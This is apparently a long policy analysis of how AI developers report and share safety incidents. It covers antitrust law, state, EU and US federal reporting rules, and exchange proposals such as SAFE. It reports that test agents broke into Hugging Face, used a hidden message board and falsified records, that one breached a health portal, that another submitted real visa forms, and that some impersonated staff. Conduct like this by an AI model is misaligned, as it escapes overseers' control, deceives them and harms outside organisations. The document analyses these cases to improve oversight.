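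Agreeing to delay a release carries more antitrust risk than sharing a warning. Suppose two developers find the same fault in their previews, and each would postpone general release if the other did too. If they agree to wait, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output, which can be illegal whatever its benefits. Even when courts weigh the benefits, arguments based on public safety have generally not succeeded.

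Caution has already limited the Forum's work. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to settle the question. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries and models that escape human oversight. It would also protect agreements to delay a model, if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing. The bill would not allow companies to exchange price or cost information. In court they would have to prove they had acted in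 good faith and almost entirely for security, and the Justice Department could still stop a project likely to increase the risks overall.

OpenAI's agents secretly passing messages to one another would probably qualify as a threat to oversight. GPT-4o's flattery would not obviously fit any of the six risks, so the bill has much the same gap as the Forum's agreement.

The bill's supporters include Google, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Just Security's article also backs it, but its writers had earlier drafted a similar proposal, and their organisation advised the sponsors. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing cyber threat information, but private parties could still sue, so Congress added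 a formal exemption in 2015. That exemption now depends on a stopgap measure that expires on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that September that the chances of progress before the end of the year were slim.

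OpenAI did not wait for an antitrust exemption. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first. Antitrust law also mainly restricts private dealings between competitors, so a developer that decides by itself to publish a safety finding runs little antitrust risk. Fear of antitrust suits may therefore explain why members say little inside the Forum, but not why they leave so much unpublished.

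### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open form of cooperation. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they generally resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false answers, while OpenAI's models declined less often and made more things up.

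Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in turn and found o3 the most robust, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned.

These results don't rank the two companies fairly. OpenAI had developed some of the attacks against its own models, so those attacks may have missed Claude's particular weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader, so the exercise also showed OpenAI a fault in its own testing.

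It is harder to tell whether either company made its models safer as a result. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It had also launched GPT-5, with improvements in several of those areas, before the results came out. Still, a company that tests a rival's models does not depend on the rival to notice or admit a fault, and everyone can read the published findings.

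The method would be laborious for the whole Forum, since six members make 15 pairs. The two companies' tests also came too late to protect anyone during a preview, because the models were already on sale. Testing earlier would require a developer to let a competitor examine an unreleased model. Google had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but the purpose was to find flaws in software, not in the model.

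## Reporting laws and government guidance: who is told and who is not

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves what to tell one another, but governments have begun to require developers to report their worst failures to officials. Such laws are already in force in California and the European Union, and will take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Officials rarely have to pass lessons on to other developers, however, and the legal definitions leave out most of the failures those developers could learn from.

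| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same | Serious incidents |
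| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| What other developers get | An anonymous yearly summary | A yearly report from the new office | Nothing the law requires |

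### California's threshold

The California Legislature's *SB 53* provides for both developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The act recognises four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
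- theft of a model's weights (the values that training sets), or tampering with them, that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the second and third kinds did not apply. Catastrophic risk under the act can involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

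Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, and it comes closest to fitting this case. OpenAI's agents had used a message board they were not supposed to have, and some had falsified their records. The exception for tests might not have applied, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But someone would still have had to conclude that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting.

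Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that some researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from tests may have happened over the summer of 2026. A small state office might not cope with reports on all of them, which is an argument for a high reporting threshold. However, INPO's analysts were screening more than 2,000 reports a year from nuclear plants by 2007.

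A competitor would learn little even from a report that met California's threshold. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or how it fixed the fault. The state can pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention other developers. The Legislature also told officials to consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's public records law.

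From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents that combines the details and leaves out names. If no incident has met the reporting threshold by then, the first summary will contain no incidents.

### New York's change of definition

The RAISE Act would not have covered the intrusion either, even if it had been in force. Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the Act and Illinois's SB 315 both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. They found that no escape so far had clearly met that definition.

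The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It included cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, or where a developer's controls critically failed. An event could count even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of a disaster, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Agents that attack a company nobody told them to attack fit the first case well. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, but the argument would have been closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to make it more like California's.

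A shorter deadline helps only if the developer notices the failure and decides that it qualifies for reporting. Employees can sometimes correct a wrong decision, and California protects those who report certain dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules, identifies New York's act as one of the few without such protection.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the New York act for giving some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They also point out that the developer of a model that anyone can download often cannot see what goes wrong when others use it. They want companies that build products on such models to have to report too, and they want common standards for describing incidents. Without them, two companies could describe the same fault so differently that nobody would recognise it as the same.

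### Europe's two definitions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

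The Act gives no deadline in days. The Commission's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets several. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company
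- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but that phrase does not appear in the Act's list of results that make an incident serious. Nobody died, no power grid or hospital stopped working, and Fischer and Presta doubt that the other two results on the list occurred. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to report the incident when it notified the EU authorities.

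The case for a legal duty is stronger if agents steal personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Most attacks that companies have disclosed did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

Another possible gap is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the AI companies' internal tests, The Next Web reported in October. One of the two OpenAI models involved was a prototype that the company never meant to release, while the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had customers. It is also debatable whether a test meant to stay inside OpenAI's systems became a real-world test when the agents got out.

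Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The European reports should be much more informative than California's. The Code calls for companies to analyse the root cause of an incident and include related patterns, such as data on near misses. They must update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident and send a final report within 60 days after that. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office could hold a detailed explanation of a fault while another developer, working only from news reports, tests a model with the same fault.

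### The October 2026 federal guidance

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report that a model has escaped from a test, but on October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance. These agencies now call advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. The term covers models that companies already train and sell, so it does not mean that those models surpass people at everything.

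NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that was not a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

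Such guidance would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring a count of deaths or damage. It could also have covered the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. If the guidance had existed then and OpenAI had followed it, officials could have heard about the board more than six weeks before the attack.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and a model follows them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. One event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face. A control incident may also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes a payment that nobody authorised.

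Which incidents count depends largely on the word "significant", and the agencies have left a common scale of severity for future work. The NSA (2026) also described control incidents more narrowly in its announcement than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the announcement might leave out a failure that its own security had contained, although the guidance includes such failures.

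The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. Practice 8 asks developers to coordinate with the people and organisations affected. OpenAI did this badly after one of its agents breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta say the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished its investigation.

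Practice 9 asks developers to notify the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

Practice 10 asks developers to share information publicly. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The headings of the three practices do not mention other developers, which would have to learn from the public account or from an official who decided to warn them.

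The guidance suits the early stages of a release. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says it mainly concerns agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, especially before deployment or with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy such agents may also use it. How to share the lessons more widely is still undecided. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, and it lists sharing incident information among the areas for further work.

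### A White House order without stated penalties

A week before the guidance came out, the White House announced that reporting was compulsory. It was responding to another failure in Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a visa form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it once in May and 19 times in August. The department did not process any of the applications, and nobody had broken into its systems.

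Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. A 72-hour deadline would have required it to do so at least five days earlier, but no state's reporting law would have covered 20 harmless visa applications.

The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just set up, said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It told Axios that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The force did not define an incident, cite a law that imposed the duty or say what would happen to a company that did not report. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia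 had signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Hoefer describes the process as broader than the agencies' guidance because it covers jailbreaks and hacks of AI companies as well as models acting on their own. The force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public and the organisations involved. The force has not announced any plan to pass lessons to other developers.

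The force will have to persuade companies to be frank with people who can punish them. One of its co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Michael's process could send reports to an agency without such powers, as happens in aviation, where reports go to NASA. But in its October statement, the force warned only that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs.

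CISA might have been a more natural place for such reports, since it already works with companies on cybersecurity. But in early October, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible role in the task force. CISA did help write the guidance published later that month, so developers may end up with two federal channels for reporting the same incident.

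### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace this mixture of state law and executive statements with a single national rule. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the auditors, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

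The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, warns that nothing in the bill ties that override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive, and developers might have no duty to report to anyone. The writer thinks adding one sentence to the bill would solve this.

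The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate cyberattacks by AI and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The antitrust bill that senators and representatives introduced in July would make it safer for developers to warn each other but would not require them to.

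### Previews in which nobody is hurt

Most of what developers learn from a limited preview comes from near misses, and the reporting laws don't cover most of these. The table applies the current rules to four things a developer might learn from a preview.

| What happens in the preview | State laws | EU duty to report serious incidents | October federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets past the misuse filters and reports it | Not covered | Not covered | Not a control incident, because a person directed the model |
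| An agent ignores the limits on its access to a customer's files | Covered only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not covered | Covered if significant, but reporting is voluntary |
| The model flatters its users | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nothing goes wrong | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The White House process may eventually cover the first case, because the task force is interested in jailbreaks. The October guidance makes the most difference in the second case, since other developers can learn a great deal from an agent that exceeds its permissions, even if a customer stops it in time. But a developer that says nothing breaks no federal law, and the customer may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

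Some other duties require developers to disclose information even if no harm has occurred. In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The act counts giving a model to outside customers as a release, so this requirement should apply to most limited previews, though not when outsiders receive the model mainly to evaluate or develop it. But the report, like a system card, comes out before the developer has learned anything from the preview.

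California also collects information about the stage before a preview, when only the company's staff use the model. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The summaries are confidential. The act does not require a similar regular summary of what customers experience during the preview.

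EU rules come closer to covering the preview itself. Developers that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, and must update it if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A near miss among preview customers in Europe could give them such a reason. The AI Office would then learn of a failure that had harmed nobody, but it would have no duty to tell another developer about to widen access to a similar model.

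## Proposals for shared exchanges and independent investigation

Several groups have proposed ways to share information about a near miss in one developer's preview with other developers who could use it. Most of the proposals specify who should report and how soon, but few would require a developer that receives a report to act on it.

An imaginary case shows the differences. A bank is trying out an unreleased AI agent in a limited preview and asks it to sort a folder of loan files. One file contains a password. The agent uses it to log in to the payroll system, against its instructions, and an employee stops the agent before it changes anything. The developer later works out that its training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when the model bypassed a permission check. Two rivals are previewing agents trained in much the same way, and all three companies plan a general release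 in three weeks. Under the state laws and the EU's duty to report serious incidents, the developer could probably keep all of this to itself.

### SAFE, a confidential exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of the new Open Secure AI Alliance.

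Members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorised to. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls and credentials, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. They would have to report incidents regardless of intent, even if a model's belief that its surroundings were simulated "may explain an incident". Five days earlier, Anthropic had offered much the same explanation for its models' break-ins.

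The payroll login would probably qualify, because the system belonged to the bank. The table combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported, under the assumption that the developer learns of the login on the day it happens.

| Deadline | What the member does | What happens in the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected | The bank already knows |
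| 72 hours | Tells customers about any credible exposure of data | The bank learns whether the agent could read payroll records |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report | SAFE's analysts learn of the login |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, if security and legal constraints allow | The rivals can read it, nine days after they released their own agents |
| 90 days | Gives an update on the fix | The rivals may learn what worked |

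The public account would come too late for this preview. SAFE could warn the rivals sooner if it counts a developer with a similar agent as an affected organisation.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose three developers run their previews over the same L days, near misses are equally likely on any of those days, and a lesson takes d days to reach the others. The share of lessons that arrive before the previews end is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is longer than L. Four business days can mean six calendar days, so if SAFE passed on a warning the day it received the report, about 71% of the lessons from a three-week preview would arrive in time. With a 30-day delay, none would. In a 60-day preview, the shares would be 90% with the six-day delay and 50% with the 30-day delay. A decision about whether to widen access has to use the pass-through q multiplied by this share.

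SAFE would also look for recurring failures and publish guidance on preventing them, possibly with tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse. A test that leaves a password in a folder and checks whether the agent uses it would suit both rivals. But the Linux Foundation describes this guidance as something organisations "can implement and verify", and only the member that had the incident gives an update on the fix, so the rivals could ignore the guidance.

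The developers may not be members of the alliance. It had more than 120 members when the draft came out, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Visa among them. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, had not joined. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was also missing from the launch. If one of those three companies had developed the bank's agent, the login would be reported to SAFE only if the bank belonged to the exchange and its contract left it free to report.

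In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and SAFE's deadlines did not yet bind anyone.

### A pilot's criticism

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. Boitano compared the harness, the software that surrounds an agent and monitors everything it does, to a flight recorder.

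Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who once reported straying into restricted airspace, thinks the comparison is sound but that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with nothing to sell. Accascina points out in the CircleID article that SAFE is built around the participating organisations and admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers". The participating organisations would in practice decide what counts as an incident and which lessons to release.

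The draft makes publication subject to safety considerations, and Accascina asks whose safety that means. A company could easily present its own embarrassment as a public danger. Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone else can review. The company that had the failure could correct errors and point out risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. In the imaginary case, SAFE could publish the password test without naming the bank or the developer, and a start-up outside any exchange could then use it.

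Accascina also wants bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help define the categories from the start. The article compares SAFE to the privately led management of internet addresses, which began in 1998 and took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. That comparison seems weaker to me than the point about publication, because the internet needs a single address system, while several incident exchanges could work for AI.

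A reader replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, and asked what leverage SAFE would have over companies that choose not to report. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which doesn't exist now. This benefit is fairly modest and would still depend on companies submitting information.

### One report for every developer

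The bank's employee saw what happened, so the first report doesn't have to come from the developer. FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that appeared as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, lets anyone prepare one report for every organisation that a flaw affects.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack that works on one model will often work on others. But each developer has its own reporting form, and telling a dozen of them can take a day or more. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. The team compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collect different information and classify harms in incompatible ways.

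The employee would fill in six required fields in FLARE-AI, or up to 30 if they had more detail to give. The software would then suggest developers, security agencies and incident databases to send the report to, and the employee would choose among them. Once delivery works fully, both rivals could read about the login the same day, even if the first developer wanted to keep it quiet. For now, FLARE-AI delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to take them. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, which is encouraging, but this does not commit them to act on any reports they receive.

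An outsider can also describe only the symptoms. The employee would not know about the reward in training, which the rivals most need to check. An earlier proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), called for a central organisation to sort flaws and coordinate the response across developers. Its staff could ask the first developer about the cause. FLARE-AI handles the form and delivery of reports, the easier part to automate.

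Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle, as the early Glasswing partners found. The Stanford proposal includes legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith researchers. A similar clause in preview contracts would be easy to add and could let customers report safety failures to other developers.

Most people would probably not think of writing to a rival developer or the government. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. The bank's employee would most likely complain only to the developer. A "forward to other developers" option on the developer's complaint form might therefore bring in more reports than a separate website.

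Outside reports matter even more for models that people download. Matias and Zhang mention a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Neither preview customers nor developers' monitoring would have detected this.

### Compulsory reports and outside investigators

The oldest of the main designs comes from *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It would require companies by law to report certain incidents, let anyone report others voluntarily, and give the public and journalists a simple channel of their own. Dixon and Frase argued that none of these channels is adequate alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, had missed incidents and produced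 records that analysts could not compare.

CSET's plan also includes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents and recommend changes, much as transport investigators do. The payroll login would probably be reported through the voluntary channel and would be too small for an investigation. But if every report used the same categories, several similar reports from customers of different developers would stand out, and the agency might then look into them.

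The United States had no AI reporting law in March 2024, but state laws have since made some reporting mandatory. The investigating agency still doesn't exist, although Senator Markey proposed something similar in September 2026.

GovAI's brief of the same month would make more near misses reportable by law. Its seven recommendations respond fairly directly to the failures of that summer:

- Developers should have to report near misses.
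- The duty should cover training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's models had no customers in the test that led them to Hugging Face.
- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents worked by invitation, on dates that OpenAI set.
- It should be easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in, but at first did not know whose.
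- The rules should specify which records developers must keep. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.
- Governments should try out safe harbours, which limit the legal use of a report against the company that made it.
- Developers should have to plan fixes, someone should check that they carry them out, and the lessons should reach the whole industry.

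Under these rules, the developer would report the payroll login to a regulator. If investigators then examined the incident, they could find the reward in training that caused it, because the developer would have had to keep the records. The rivals would then learn the cause, which the bank's employee could not have told them.

Rival developers might not learn what went wrong within three weeks. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents involved only six days on site, yet its report appeared five weeks after the company's first disclosure. A regulator would therefore have to send an early warning and follow it with the full explanation, as aviation investigators do. The recommendations also include checking that the first developer fixes its fault, but they place no matching duty on its rivals.

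Ortega (2025) proposes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

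If the developer had claimed that its agents respect permission checks, the payroll login would weaken that claim, and nobody would need to argue about how much harm it could have done. This is a good way to include near misses. However, the developer writes the case, so it has an incentive to claim as little as it can. Ortega also limits the plan to national security threats from publicly deployed systems, which would leave out many previews, but accepts that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

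Only this design includes the power to give orders to every relevant developer. That power would work like an airworthiness directive combined with a new design rule. The agency using it would need to understand several companies' models well enough to know which of them an order should cover.

### Learning and punishment in separate systems

Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that these systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems.

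Under this arrangement, a full account of the payroll login, including the reward in training, would go to a body that cannot punish anyone. A regulator would get a separate notice only if the harm crossed some threshold. The White House's task force would be a poor choice to receive the full account because one of its co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can penalize companies.

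A country that built only the confidential system would give up the benefits of accountability. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where these laws applied, possibly because companies took more care.

Copying NASA's aviation reporting system would not guarantee that companies take part. American railways have a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete more intensely than airlines on the things a report might reveal. They also have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. I expect a voluntary exchange for AI would at first look more like the railway programme than the aviation one.

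### Reports as evidence against the reporter

Developers have recent reasons to fear that disclosure will bring enforcement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. The European Commission also reportedly planned to investigate both companies after they disclosed that agents had escaped from tests. A lawyer advising the developer in the imaginary case would point out that nobody can subpoena documents about a near miss they don't know about.

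SAFE would not give companies legal immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that the records a company keeps for SAFE could be used in a lawsuit against it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But the companies with the most to lose had not joined the alliance.

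Companies can also get into trouble for saying too little. The EU's AI Office began its inquiry after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, and Cruise lost its permits partly for leaving out the worst of what it knew. Silence might not have kept regulators away from OpenAI for long, since Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, which GovAI wants governments to pilot. It could stop a regulator from using a report against the developer that submitted it, while leaving the regulator free to act on evidence from elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues suggested a safe harbour in 2024, along with a kind of bond for voluntary schemes. A developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A developer that withheld information would then lose money, but only if someone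 could detect the omission.

The reader who questioned SAFE's leverage also doubted that, after a summer of escapes, lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity pilots get. That seems right for serious incidents, but a safe harbour for near misses that a company reports promptly would be much easier to defend. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

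Some organisations publish near misses without any legal protection. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. They did no harm, and both organisations published detailed accounts in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was candid partly because it knew the other would publish.

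Epoch AI also proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor tests as they run and report fully afterwards. Neely admits that two small organisations are weak evidence. The pressure Neely describes would also be weaker in a preview, where the developer can make the customer promise to keep quiet.

### Dangerous detail

Some findings would help criminals if they became public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

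The two companies said they would move to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. Other organisations could still act on the warning and bring forward their own plans without knowing how the attacks work, but outsiders could not judge how urgent the problem was. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, others may find them too, so withholding the methods probably only delays their discovery.

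Few near misses in a preview are this sensitive. A criminal learns nothing useful from hearing that an agent used a password it found in a file. Wei and Heim similarly say that sharing details of security flaws carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning. A report of the payroll login could go into a public bulletin, but a jailbreak that works on several models belongs in a closed exchange, at least until developers have dealt with it.

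### Help for competitors

A safety finding can also improve a rival's product. Banks will pay more for an agent that respects permission checks, and explaining why the first agent ignored them would reveal something about how its developer trains models. Sharing could add to the risks it was supposed to reduce if it helps every company build more capable agents sooner.

Developers can limit this by sharing the failure and a test for it, but not the fix. Rivals would know what to look for but would have to find their own fix. That is slower and wastes some effort, but it gives away much less. The Frontier Model Forum's rule that members may use shared findings only for safety and security is another partial answer, though it is hard to enforce when the same training makes a model both safer and more useful.

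A duty that applies to every company also removes the disadvantage of being the only one to admit its faults. This may be why developers sometimes ask for common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised transparency requirements for frontier developers and public support for independent assessments, and it cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. The developer in the imaginary case would lose less by describing its training mistake if its two rivals had to describe theirs.

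### Too many reports

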